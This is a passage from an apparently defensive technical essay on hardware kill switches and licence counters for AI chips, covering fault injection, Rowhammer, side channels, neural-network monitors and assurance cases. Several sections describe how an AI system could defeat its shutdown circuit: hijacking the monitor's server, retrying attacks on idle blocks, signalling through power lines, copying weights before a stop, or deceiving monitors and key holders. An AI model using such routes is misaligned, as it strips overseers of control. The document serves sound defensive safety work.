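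Sampling therefore suits an owner who has to unlock thousands of chips, but it gives almost no protection against someone who swaps the one chip that will guard a dangerous AI system. For that chip, the buyer needs a test that leaves it intact, such as measuring its power consumption from outside. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) notes that such measurements need no help from the designer but are worse at locating a change and may need larger samples. HAMLOCK's overhead would often be too small to stand out. A detector built into the chip isn't reliable either, because a factory that adds a Trojan can also disable the detector.

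If Petrie's 10,000 security blocks are all copies of one layout, an attacker who edits that layout before manufacture changes every block. Petrie suggests producing several layouts from the same RTL, which would force the attacker to make several edits. Equivalence checking can link each layout to the same proof.

A second factory helps if the two chips work in series. Two unrelated factories could each make a chip containing the network circuit with one stored bit, and every packet would pass through both chips. A Trojan in one chip would then have no effect by itself. The licence counter is harder to duplicate this way because it is part of an AI chip that one factory makes in one piece.

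Guo, He and Jin, in *Runtime SoC Trust Verification using Integrated Symbolic Execution and Solver*, propose that a trusted factory make a checking chip that contains a SAT solver and locks parts of an untrusted chip unless they pass its check. In their one example, on a reconfigurable chip, the solver took about 9 seconds to reject a part with a Trojan and 7,873 clock cycles to accept the clean version. However, the untrusted factory supplies the formula that the solver checks, and the paper doesn't explain what would stop a dishonest factory from supplying the formula for the clean circuit.

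Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which are reconfigurable chips, are a possible remedy. The factory makes a grid of general-purpose logic, and the buyer loads the circuit afterwards. A saboteur at the factory doesn't know which part of the grid will hold `stop`, so a Trojan is hard to target at it. The risk moves to the file that configures the chip and the tools that produce it, and Amgain and colleagues list a malicious FPGA toolchain among the ways to install their attack. Most FPGAs also let someone load a new configuration later. If the AI system's software can reach that function, it can replace the safety circuit as easily as it could rewrite a program, so the buyer has to lock the configuration permanently or use an FPGA that can be configured only once.

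## Test the circuit against physical effects the proof leaves out

Every proof so far assumes that a stored bit changes only at a clock tick, and only to the value the RTL gives it. Suppose the licence counter's allowance, `a`, has reached 0, so both ports are silent. If a disturbance flips the top bit of `a`, `a` becomes 128 and the ports can perform another 128 operations without a licence.

Such a fault requires no change to the chip, unlike a hardware Trojan. A gate needs a short time to settle after its inputs change, and engineers choose a clock speed that lets every gate settle before the next tick. A lower supply voltage slows the gates, and a faster clock gives them less time. If a gate is still settling at the tick, a flip-flop may store the wrong value. Design tools check the timing for a stated range of voltages, temperatures and clock speeds, and outside that range the chip may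 not do what the RTL describes.

Some bit flips happen by accident, for example because of cosmic rays. Causing them on purpose is called fault injection, and attackers have traditionally done it with lasers or modified power supplies. An AI system has no such equipment, so it could inject faults only if software alone can cause them.

### Voltage and clock settings

Most processors let software adjust their voltage and clock speed to save energy, and researchers have used these controls to cause faults. *A Survey of Published Attacks on Intel SGX* (2020) covers CLKscrew, a 2017 attack that used the clock controls of ARM processors against TrustZone, a protected area for security-critical code. It also covers Plundervolt, an attack that briefly lowered the voltage of Intel processors and corrupted calculations inside SGX enclaves. The researchers could then work out complete cryptographic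 keys from the wrong results.

*V0LTpwn* (2019) reported similar faults in ordinary programs, the operating system and enclaves. Intel confirmed the findings and was working on a fix when the paper appeared. Intel had designed enclaves to stay secure even if malicious software controlled the rest of the machine, and a safety circuit has to meet the same requirement.

These attacks have practical limits. According to *Do Not Trust Power Management* (2024), attackers typically have to install their own driver or operating-system module. Some chips don't give the operating system direct control of the voltage, voltage regulators react slowly, and settings that cause faults on one device may not work on another. An AI system running as an ordinary program would usually lack the necessary access but might gain it by taking over the server's operating system.

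GPUs have the same weakness. *Lightning* (2021) found that software drivers could set both the voltage and clock speed of NVIDIA GPUs, and that two permitted settings could be unsafe in combination. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes an attack in which software on the host computer caused random errors in a GPU's calculations. A later version of the attack made an image classifier give wrong answers. Some vendors have responded by disabling software access to these settings.

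A safety circuit's designers can do this from the start. If the RTL includes the registers that control the circuit's voltage and clock, a solver can also prove that no software write reaches them.

### Bit flips in GPU memory

Repeatedly reading one row of memory can flip bits in neighbouring rows. This effect, called Rowhammer, doesn't require control over the voltage or clock. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) used it to flip eight bits in the memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. A single flip was enough to reduce the accuracy of image classifiers by 56% to 80%. The attack worked only with error-correcting code (ECC) switched off, and the attacker had to run a program on the same GPU as the victim.

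ECC stores extra bits alongside the data, which let these GPUs correct one flipped bit in each protected group and detect two. NVIDIA confirmed the problem, and a July 2025 notice, quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), pointed customers to ECC as a mitigation. AMD's *GPUHammer* (2025) gave similar advice about its own products.

Rowhammer attacks on GPUs became more serious in 2026. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* describes two that used bit flips in GPU memory to take over the whole host computer. They worked only when the IOMMU, the unit that checks each device's memory requests, was off, as it is by default in the BIOS. A third attack, *GPUBreach* (2026), took over the host even with the IOMMU on. Error-correcting code (ECC) memory still stopped all three.

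In August, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that ECC can fail too. With ECC off, the researchers caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four models of workstation GPU, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. They could test ECC only on the A6000, because the cloud provider that rented them the other cards didn't offer it. With ECC on, the A6000 suffered an uncorrectable error every hour or two, and each one made the card unusable until a reset. The researchers also took control of the host computer from a program without special rights. Preparation took four days and the attack less than two minutes.

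NVIDIA now recommends combining ECC with IOMMU isolation, according to OSG's *NVIDIA GPUThor Rowhammer Security Guidance* (2026), a notice to operators of shared research computers. The guidance describes ECC alone as incomplete protection and notes that a driver update can't fully solve the problem. One version of the takeover worked even with both protections on, although it relied on a rare triple flip. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that the researchers believe a complete fix requires new hardware.

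Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on the other GPUs they tested, including newer models and one with HBM2, an older version of the memory used in large AI chips. Those GPUs may be immune, or they may have defences that a more sophisticated attack could get past.

Rowhammer affects memory that stores bits as small electric charges, so it doesn't directly threaten the flip-flops in the licence counter. It does threaten a monitor's program or a record of used licences if either is stored in such memory. ECC's failure shows how a correct design can fail. The code was designed only to correct one flipped bit and detect two. A proof that the ECC circuit did this would have remained valid even when three flips produced a wrong value that the GPU accepted as correct.

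The GPU also responded too slowly to errors it detected. After finding a double flip, it let the running program continue for about 10 milliseconds, long enough for another version of the takeover to work on machines with the IOMMU off. In that time, two ports running at a billion cycles a second could perform 20 million operations. A safety circuit therefore needs a deadline for responding to faults as well as to `stop`.

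### Leaks through timing and power

A circuit's running time and power consumption can depend on the data it handles, so someone who measures them may learn about that data. Comparing two copies of the circuit, as in the proof about secret inputs, can reveal leaks that change a signal in some clock cycle. But the RTL doesn't represent power consumption, so two copies with identical outputs can still draw different amounts of current.

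The circuit might reveal a cryptographic key, for example through its power use. Petrie's main security block avoids this risk by storing only a public key. Forzani's memory-bus switch shares a secret key with the monitor, and an AI system that learned the key could forge messages. Software can sometimes measure power without a physical probe. In 2020, the PLATYPUS attack recovered keys from energy readings that Intel processors supplied to software, and Intel and operating-system developers then restricted access to those readings.

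Designers can reduce such leaks with masking. To mask a secret bit `s`, the circuit stores a random bit `r` and the XOR of `s` and `r` instead of `s` itself. Each stored bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever `s` is, so measuring only one of them reveals nothing about `s`. Tools can prove that no single wire in a masked circuit depends on the secret, but an attacker who combines measurements of several wires may still recover it.

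The AI system could also send messages deliberately, by alternating between heavy and light computation so that an accomplice can read the pattern from the power line. Masking doesn't help, because the signal is deliberate. In the 2018 PowerHammer experiments, a program on an ordinary computer sent up to 1,000 bits a second to a sensor on that computer's power cable. At that rate, sending a 256-bit key would take a quarter of a second, but sending a terabyte of model weights would take about 250 years.

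A proof that `allow` stays at 0 doesn't rule out such messages. To limit them, engineers can smooth the power supply, keep untrusted people away from the cables, and measure how many bits still get through.

### Thompson's evolved circuit

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary search to design an FPGA circuit that would distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000. He started with 50 random configurations for a block of 100 logic cells. The search loaded each one onto the real chip, measured how well it worked, then combined and altered the best to produce the next generation.

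After several thousand generations, the search produced a circuit that performed the task without a clock. Some of its cells had no connected path to the output, but when Thompson fixed their values, the circuit worked less well. Those cells must have influenced the others physically, perhaps through the power supply or electrical interference. The circuit also worked less well in a different part of the chip, or at temperatures outside the range it had evolved in.

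Thompson's search used no knowledge of electronics. It exploited effects outside the digital model because it tested circuits on real hardware and kept whatever improved the score. An AI system, or any automated search for an attack, could in principle exploit such effects in the same way without understanding the physics.

But the experiment doesn't show that an AI system could defeat a safety circuit this way. Thompson's search could rewire the circuit itself, while an AI system can normally change only the inputs to a fixed one. The search also ran roughly 200,000 trials and scored each one, so it could detect small improvements. An AI system attacking the licence counter might see only that the port still sent nothing. Thompson's chip also hadn't been designed to resist the search.

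Designers can preserve these advantages by limiting the number of attempts and hiding partial progress. The GPUs in the GPUThor study exposed partial progress by letting any program read how many memory errors the card had corrected. Administrators need that count to detect attacks, but untrusted programs don't.

### Prove the properties again with faults

Formal methods can cover some physical faults if engineers add them to the model. In the licence counter, they can add an 8-bit input, `fa`, and XOR it with the next value of `a`. Wherever `fa` has a 1, the circuit stores the opposite bit. The solver can give `fa` any value, under the assumption that at most one bit flips per cycle.

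The original counter then fails P1 in a single step, because the allowance can rise from 0 to 128 without a licence. One remedy is to store a second copy, `b`, with every bit inverted:

```
assign ok     = (b == ~a);
assign accept = valid & ~stop;

assign op1 = req1 & ~stop & ~accept & ok & (a >= 1);
assign op2 = req2 & ~stop & ~accept & ok & (a >= 2);

always @(posedge clk)
  if (reset | stop | ~ok) begin
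    a <= 0 ^ fa;                b <= 255 ^ fb;
  end else if (accept) begin
    a <= 200 ^ fa;              b <= 55 ^ fb;
  end else begin
    a <= (a - op1 - op2) ^ fa;  b <= (b + op1 + op2) ^ fb;
  end

assume property (@(posedge clk) $onehot0({fa, fb}));
```

The last line allows at most one of the 16 fault bits to be 1 in any cycle. The fault inputs exist only in the model, not in the chip. If the copies disagree, `ok` is 0, both ports stop in the same cycle, and the circuit clears the allowance. The user may therefore lose the rest of a licence because of an accidental flip.

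An ordinary copy would also detect any single flip, but the inverted copy is better at detecting disturbances that push many bits the same way. If a voltage dip set every stored bit to 1, two ordinary copies would both contain 255, and the circuit would miss the fault. With the inverted copy, `a` would be 255 but inverting `b` would give 0, so the circuit would detect the mismatch.

P1 now needs different wording because a flip can still raise the number stored in `a`, even though the ports won't use it. Engineers therefore define the usable allowance as `a` when the copies match and 0 when they don't, and prove that this never rises without a licence. For P3, the inductive invariant is that `u` is at most 200 and that `a + u` is also at most 200 whenever the copies match. A single flip makes the copies differ, which stops the ports, and the next cycle clears the allowance. The proof holds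 even if one bit flips in every cycle.

If the assumption allows two flips at once, the solver immediately finds an attack. It flips the top bits of `a` and `b`, so 0 becomes 128 in both copies. Of the 120 possible pairs among the 16 stored bits, only eight consist of the same bit in both copies. A random double flip would therefore rarely succeed, but an attacker may be able to target a matching pair. Engineers should place matching bits far apart on the chip, because one particle or laser pulse might otherwise flip both.

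Stored bits aren't the only targets. A disturbance can also give a wire the wrong value for one cycle, as these examples show for a counter whose allowance is otherwise correct:

| Fault | Extra operations, original counter | Extra operations with inverted copy |
|---|---|---|
| Top bit of `a` flips from 0 to 1 | 128 | 0 |
| Top bits of `a` and `b` flip together, starting from an allowance of 0 | Not applicable | 128 |
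| Port 1 operates, but the wire that tells the counter so reads 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `valid` reads 1 without a licence when the allowance is 0 | 200 | 200 |

The inverted copy doesn't detect the fault on `valid`, because both copies correctly load a full licence that nobody issued. P3 doesn't detect it either, because the false approval counts as a new licence. To find this attack, engineers have to let the solver disturb `valid` and compare the outcome with the signature checker's original result. They could then make the checker send its approval as a pattern on several wires, so that a fault on one wire isn't enough to fake an approval.

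Synthesis can remove the protection. Without faults, `b` is always the inverse of `a`, so a design tool may delete `b` to save space and invert `a` instead. The change could pass equivalence checking, because the two circuits behave the same when there are no faults. Engineers have to tell the tool to keep `b` and repeat the fault analysis on the netlist.

Two published tools work at this level. One is FIVER, which Richter-Brockmann and colleagues presented in 2021. It uses decision diagrams instead of a SAT solver to represent every input at once. On one round of a protected version of CRAFT, a small cipher, it analysed more than 90 million combinations of faults in under 50 minutes, covering all 2¹²⁸ inputs. The researchers also applied it to protected versions of the ciphers LED and AES.

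Nasahl and colleagues built SYNFI in 2022 and used it on OpenTitan. They found serious weaknesses in OpenTitan's AES encryption circuit, which had no fault protection at the time. They designed countermeasures, checked them with SYNFI and contributed them to the project. They also used SYNFI to confirm that the controller that sets the chip to test or production mode already had adequate protection against the faults they modelled.

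These results suggest that fault analysis is practical for a circuit the size of a safety circuit, but it gets harder as the number of simultaneous faults grows. A signature checker with 9,000 gates has about 40 million pairs of gates and 120 billion sets of three. The proof also doesn't establish how many faults an attacker can cause at once. For example, GPU owners relied on error-correcting codes (ECC) until someone produced three bit flips in one group of bits.

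### When a thousand blocks fail together

Petrie expects the off-switch to withstand voltage and laser glitches because it has many blocks, and these attacks are usually unreliable even against a single circuit. Suppose a chip has 1,000 blocks, and an attack defeats each one with probability one half. If the blocks fail independently, the chance that they all fail is 0.5¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹.

Now suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that all the blocks share a flaw the attacker can use. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. If q is the chance of a shared flaw and p the chance of defeating one of n blocks without it, the chance of defeating them all is q + (1 − q)pⁿ:

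| Number of blocks | Chance all fail, if independent | Chance all fail, with a possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 506 |
| 20 | About 1 in a million | 1 in 999 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10³⁰¹ | 1 in 1,000 |

Adding more blocks hardly helps after about 20. Halving the chance of a shared flaw would help far more than going from 20 blocks to 1,000. A SAT proof can rule out mistakes in the blocks' common RTL, but the blocks may also share a power supply, a clock, a layout and a signing key.

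The calculation also assumes that the attacker gets one attempt per block. But an idle block keeps its allowance, so an attacker who can trick individual blocks into accepting a false licence could leave the unlocked blocks idle and retry the rest. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, unlocking 1,000 blocks would take about 2,000 attempts. If one voltage dip could affect every block and each responded independently, about 11 dips would usually be enough.

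Petrie proposes two measures that help with this. Blocks could perform their critical checks at random times, so that a brief dip catches only a few of them. If each of 1,000 blocks chose one of 100 cycles, a one-cycle dip would catch about ten. Glitch detectors could also reset a block's allowance. If a detector cleared every block on the chip after one suspicious event, the attacker would lose all earlier successes.

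### Separate power, glitch detectors and different designs

A single safety circuit can have its own voltage regulator and clock, which the AI system's software can't adjust. This removes the easiest software attacks and makes a voltage dip caused by the AI processor's workload less likely to reach the circuit. Separate regulators and clocks are much less practical for thousands of blocks spread throughout a chip. A single circuit on the same chip as the processor is still exposed to the processor's heat. A signal crossing between the two clocks can also change just as a flip-flop samples it, leaving the flip-flop's output briefly between 0 and 1. Engineers usually add extra flip-flops to give the value time to settle, but an ordinary RTL proof doesn't show that this works.

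A glitch detector has to be sensitive enough to catch attacks, but not so sensitive that it halts legitimate work when heavy computation causes normal voltage dips. Its response also has to suit the circuit, since a reset is safe for the licence counter but not for the circuit with one stored bit. A solver can prove that an alarm leads to a safe state, but engineers have to measure real chips to find out when the detector raises the alarm.

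Petrie also recommends mixing several block designs on a chip. If an attacker had to defeat two designs, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an exploitable flaw, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in a million, provided the flaws were independent. But people who solve the same problem separately often make related mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program that students had written separately. Several versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Designs that depend on different principles, such as random nonces and stored licence counts, probably share fewer weaknesses than two teams' versions of the same circuit.

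After designing the circuit, engineers still need to attack manufactured chips by varying the voltage, clock speed and temperature beyond the permitted range, and by running the most demanding workloads they can find on the neighbouring processor. If a million attempts at one setting all fail, the chance of success per attempt is below about 3 in a million, with 95% confidence. An AI system that made a million attempts a day could still average up to about three successes a day, so the circuit should also shut down after a small number of detected faults and stay off until a person has inspected it.

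## Check the signal that triggers the circuit and what the circuit can reach

P2 describes only what the licence counter does after `stop` rises. If the monitor misses an attack and `stop` stays at 0, the AI system keeps running, even though the proof is still valid. Judging the whole system therefore also requires estimating how likely a stop signal is to arrive and how much a stopped circuit prevents.

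### The odds of a stop

For a stop to work, a monitor has to notice the danger, someone has to act on the warning, the signal has to arrive, and the circuit has to obey. Suppose the chances are as follows, each assuming that the steps before it succeeded:

| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| The monitor notices the danger | 0.95 |
| Someone acts on the warning | 0.90 |
| The signal reaches the circuit | 0.99 |
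| The circuit obeys | 1 |

Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.846, so even a perfect circuit would stop the AI system only about 85% of the time. A circuit that worked 999 times in 1,000 would lower that rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, from 84.65% to 84.56%. Raising the chance that someone acts from 0.90 to 0.95 would add 4.7 percentage points.

This arithmetic undervalues the proof when there is an adversary. An AI system that finds the one input in a thousand on which the circuit fails can use it every time, which reduces the 0.999 to 0. It can also lower the chances at the other steps, by an amount that figures from ordinary operation can't predict. For example, an AI system that takes over the server on which the monitor runs could hide evidence, delay the warning and discard the signal. If that one break-in cut each of the first three chances to 50%, the total would fall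 from 85% to 12.5%.

Adding more checks helps only if they miss different things. Axios reports that Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. Half of the attacks escaped all ten runs, and only eight were caught all ten times. If each run had an independent 50% chance of catching an attack, only about one attack in 1,000 would escape all ten. The research organisation METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

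A more sensitive monitor can make people less likely to act. If an AI system takes a million actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000, staff face 1,000 false alarms a day and may start to dismiss them. They may also hesitate to act on a real alarm. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told USA Today that shutting off a data centre stops all its other work, which exposes the company to liability and angry customers. He said it may not be rational for the people responsible to use the switch unless they are liable for failing to use it.

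A bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 would let the government order a company to turn a model off. Vermeer thinks an operator is better placed than an official to act quickly and to know that a shutdown is necessary. But in a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, cited in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time.

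### When the monitor is a neural network

Forzani's memory-bus switch relies on a trusted monitor. In practice, the monitor is often another AI model, because nobody can write down rules that cover every dangerous action. Such a model learns from examples and can make mistakes that a person wouldn't.

An adversarial example is an input deliberately modified to make a model give the wrong answer. In the best-known cases, changes to a photograph that are too small for a person to notice alter the model's classification. A monitored AI system chooses its own words and actions, so it chooses much of its monitor's input.

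Unlike an accident, an adaptive adversary changes its approach according to what the monitor catches, and can repeat whatever gets through. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on defences against prompt injection, in which text that an AI agent reads contains hidden instructions. On one small model, averaged over the defences, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time, while attacks that could adapt to each defence succeeded 41.8% of the time.

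Researchers have studied robustness most thoroughly in image classifiers. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 models trained to resist adversarial examples. One test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The most robust model classified 93.6% of unaltered photographs correctly, but only 75.3% under a standard set of attacks. The 75.3% is an upper limit, because a better attack might succeed more often. The best ordinary model classifies 99.5% of unaltered photographs correctly, so robustness also comes with lower accuracy when there is no attack. A monitor with lower accuracy would raise more false alarms or miss more attacks.

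A robust model can still be consistently wrong. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because exactly one classifier in each pair had to match. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that weren't used to make the images. They agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time.

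### What a proof about a neural network covers

Engineers can also use formal methods on the monitor itself. The usual property is local robustness. For a given input x and a small distance ε, it requires that:

```
for every x′ within ε of x:   class(x′) = class(x)
```

A tiny monitor with two measurements as inputs shows how a proof works:

```
h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 - x2)
alarm if h1 + h2 > 1.25
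```

When `x1` is 0.8 and `x2` is 0.3, the sum of `h1` and `h2` is 1.6, so the alarm goes off. To prove that it still goes off if each measurement changes by up to 0.1, a tool can reason like this:

1. `x1` lies between 0.7 and 0.9, and `x2` between 0.2 and 0.4.
2. `h1` is therefore at least 0.9 and `h2` at least 0.3. Together they are at least 1.2, which isn't enough.
3. This estimate is too cautious. `h1` is lowest when `x2` is 0.2 and `h2` is lowest when `x2` is 0.4, and `x2` can't be both.
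4. The tool splits the range of `x2` at 0.3. In the lower half, `h1` is at least 0.9 and `h2` at least 0.4. In the upper half, they are at least 1.0 and 0.3. The sum is at least 1.3 in both halves, so the alarm always goes off.

The best tools run refined versions of this method, called branch and bound, on GPUs. The number of splits can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Neural-network verification is at least as hard as SAT, because any SAT formula can be turned into a network verification problem.

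Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The networks had between a few hundred and 138 million parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. But the largest, an image classifier, accounted for only 18 questions, and in some of those the attacker could change only one pixel. Two small vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, had about 70,000 parameters each, while the language models that companies use as monitors can have billions.

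The guarantees are also weaker than the competition scores suggest. Six of the networks came from recent work on training classifiers to be provably robust. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values changed by up to 8 out of 255, the winning tool could prove a correct and stable answer for only about 35% of photographs. It ran out of time on just over 1%, so the low figure is mostly due to the networks, which classified only 57% of photographs correctly even with no attack.

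The tools are also less trustworthy than a SAT solver with certificates. Eight of the 13 entrants gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues call requiring certificates for proofs a longer-term goal. Many tools model exact arithmetic, but real chips round numbers, so a borderline input can get different answers on different hardware.

The competition's closest equivalent to a monitor for text is a sentence filter with about 4,000 parameters. One version has to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers generate rephrasings of a sentence, draw the smallest box that contains the numbers for all the rephrasings, and try to prove that the filter gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produces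 the numbers, and a new rephrasing may fall outside the box.

None of these proofs shows that a monitor recognises dangerous behaviour. Local robustness only requires similar inputs to get the same answer, so a monitor that called everything harmless would pass. A stronger property would need a formal definition of danger, which brings back the specification problem. According to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), researchers concentrate on local robustness partly because specifying what the network should do is often impractical or impossible. If engineers had a complete definition of danger that a computer could check quickly, they could build that check directly instead of using a neural network.

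### Triggers that need no judgement

A circuit can count or compare without having to recognise danger. Engineers can prove much more about such triggers, but each one lets some harm through:

| Trigger | What engineers can prove | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Operation count | The chip performs at most N operations per licence | Any harm that takes N operations or fewer |
| Bandwidth limit | At most N bytes leave through the guarded port in each period | Short harmful messages, such as a password or an attack on another computer |
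| Expiring licence | The chip stops unless a new valid licence arrives | Everything before the licence expires, and everything afterwards if someone renews it |
| Human switch | The ports stop in the same cycle as the signal | Everything until someone presses it |

Bandwidth limits are particularly well suited to guarding against the theft of a model's weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) recommends a physical limit because it holds even if nobody detects the theft. Anthropic already limits outgoing data, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

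How long the limit delays a thief depends on the size of the stolen file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes. At 10 gigabytes a day, copying it out would take 200 days. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work suggesting that thieves could compress a model to about 1 bit per parameter and recover some of the lost performance by retraining it. The file would then be 125 gigabytes and take 12.5 days to copy out.

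Defenders can use compression too. Ordinary text compresses much better than weights, so a data centre that compresses its answers can set a lower limit on outgoing data without inconveniencing its users. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that the most capable models answer only questions from a weaker model, within a strict limit on bits, and that the weaker model write the full text.

The network circuit with an allowance could enforce such a limit. If a packet holds at most 1,500 bytes, an allowance of 1,000 packets lets the AI system send at most 1.5 megabytes per renewal. The proof would have to cover packet length as well as packet count. It would not cover information that the AI system conveys through the timing of its packets.

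With expiring licences, a lost signal stops the chip instead of letting it run, so the 0.99 probability of delivery no longer reduces the chance of a stop. If someone must deliberately approve every renewal, hesitating also stops the chip, and the chance of a stop rises from 85% to 95%. If a program renews licences automatically, someone still has to intervene to stop the chip, and the chance is only 85.5%. In either case, an authoriser who doesn't notice the danger will let the licence renew.

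In the firmware design of *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, each licence allows a certain number of clock cycles. A chip whose clock keeps running while idle would use up its licence, so its owner couldn't save the licence for later. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that a chip without a licence could slow down instead of stopping. This disrupts legitimate users less, but a chip running at a tenth of its speed can still do the same harm if it runs ten times as long.

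Designers can combine a learned monitor with these simpler limits. The limit of 200 operations per licence holds whatever the monitor does, so the monitor can only stop the chip earlier. The limit no longer protects against a deceived monitor if that monitor also approves licences, because an AI system that deceived it would get another 200 operations whenever it needed them.

### Harm before the stop, and copies after it

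Under OpenAI's procedure, staff have up to 30 minutes to decide whether an alarm is false. At 10 gigabits a second, the 2-terabyte model would take about 27 minutes to copy, and the compressed version would take 100 seconds. A bandwidth limit therefore has to be in force before the alarm, because stopping the original chip does not stop a copy already running elsewhere.

The same model may also be running in many places from the beginning. The Indian Express (2026) notes that large AI systems run across several data centres, with backup systems that preserve their work in an outage. Stopping such a system requires a circuit at every site and a signal that reaches every circuit. Operators also have to know which systems to stop. Participants in RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise advised the US president during a fictional cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out who was behind the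 attack emerged as a key need.

An agent may not depend on a single model, because its harness, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions, can send requests to a different model if the first one stops responding. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that a harness might be only 20 to 30 lines of code, and that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. But a harness can't do much without a capable model, and the most capable models need large numbers of advanced chips. Even without guaranteeing a stop, safety circuits in most of those chips would leave a rogue agent with weaker models or fewer places to run.

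A proof about new chips gives no control over chips without the circuit, which will remain in use for years. Adding a circuit to an existing data centre's network connection could limit what its chips send out, but not what they compute.

### Keys, pressure and wrongful shutdown

Whoever can sign licences can keep an AI system running, and whoever can prevent signing can stop every chip that relies on those licences. Petrie would require several independent parties to sign. With five key holders, the number of signatures required determines how hard each attack is:

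| Signatures required | Holders an attacker must control to issue a licence | Holders an attacker must disable to block all licences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The last two columns always add up to 6, so making one attack harder makes the other easier. Adding key holders would make both harder, provided they are independent. Five employees of one company may have the same manager, who can press them all to sign. An AI system could also send all five the same false evidence that it is safe. Proving with a solver that the circuit requires three valid signatures doesn't show that three people would refuse to give them.

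An attacker who destroyed all the signing keys would eventually disable every chip. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in different places, though each backup is another target for thieves. If an attacker cuts the network, operators could send licences by satellite or carry them to the data centre on a storage device. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would leave time for this.

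An attacker can also cause a wrongful shutdown by raising `stop`, which P1, P2 and P3 don't rule out. Petrie makes it a goal that nobody can use the security blocks to prevent legitimate work, but proving that a design meets this goal requires assumptions about `stop`, the licences and the people who control them. The attacker might not need access to the wire if the monitor is a neural network, because an outsider could send the AI system harmless material that the monitor misclassifies as dangerous, and the monitor would then raise `stop`.

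The Indian Express notes that abruptly shutting down AI systems could disrupt power grids and financial systems. An attacker might also trigger the safety circuit to disable an AI system that defends a network. Designers could require authentication for the stop signal, but authentication takes time and gives an AI system another step to obstruct.

One compromise is to let any one of several people stop the AI system immediately but require a group to restart it. A single malicious or mistaken person could then cause an outage but couldn't release a dangerous system. The outage would last until the group met, so a hospital or power company would need a way to work without the AI system. If it had none, its staff would have a strong reason to bypass the circuit.

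## Judge a claim that the hardware is proved safe

A company that calls its shutdown hardware "formally verified" may have proved only a few properties of the RTL. To judge such a claim, a buyer or regulator needs the whole safety argument, including the parts that no solver can check.

### An assurance case for the licence counter

An assurance case sets out that argument as a tree. The claim at the top splits into sub-claims that together would make it true, and these split again until each is small enough to support with evidence. The tree includes the evidence for each of these smallest claims and the assumptions behind it. Britain has required a similar document, the safety case, for offshore oil and gas platforms since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people.

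Take the licence counter with its inverted copy, attached to a microcontroller that GAROTA protects. The top claim is that the AI chip performs at most 200 operations for each licence the authoriser has signed. It has three branches:

- **A:** The counter allows at most 200 operations per approval.
- **B:** Each approval comes from a different signed licence.
- **C:** The properties and the two ports cover everything the claim is about.

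| Leaf | Evidence | Rests on | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1. In the RTL, `v` never exceeds 200, and no port operates while `accept` is 1 | Inductive invariants with certificates | Proof | The clock ticks regularly |
| A2. The netlist behaves like the RTL | Equivalence check | Proof | Test mode is off |
| A3. The chip contains that netlist | Electrical tests, images of sampled chips | Measurement | The other chips match the sample |
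| A4. Faults never exceed one flipped bit per cycle | Attacks on manufactured chips | Measurement | Real attackers can do no more than the testers did |
| B1. Only the trusted program can raise `valid` | GAROTA's proof, plus one about the connecting line of RTL | Proof | The processor matches GAROTA's model of it |
| B2. The program approves each licence at most once | Proof about the program | Proof | Malware can't erase the record of used licences |
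| B3. Nobody can forge a signature | Decades of failed attacks on the scheme | Measurement | No better attack exists |
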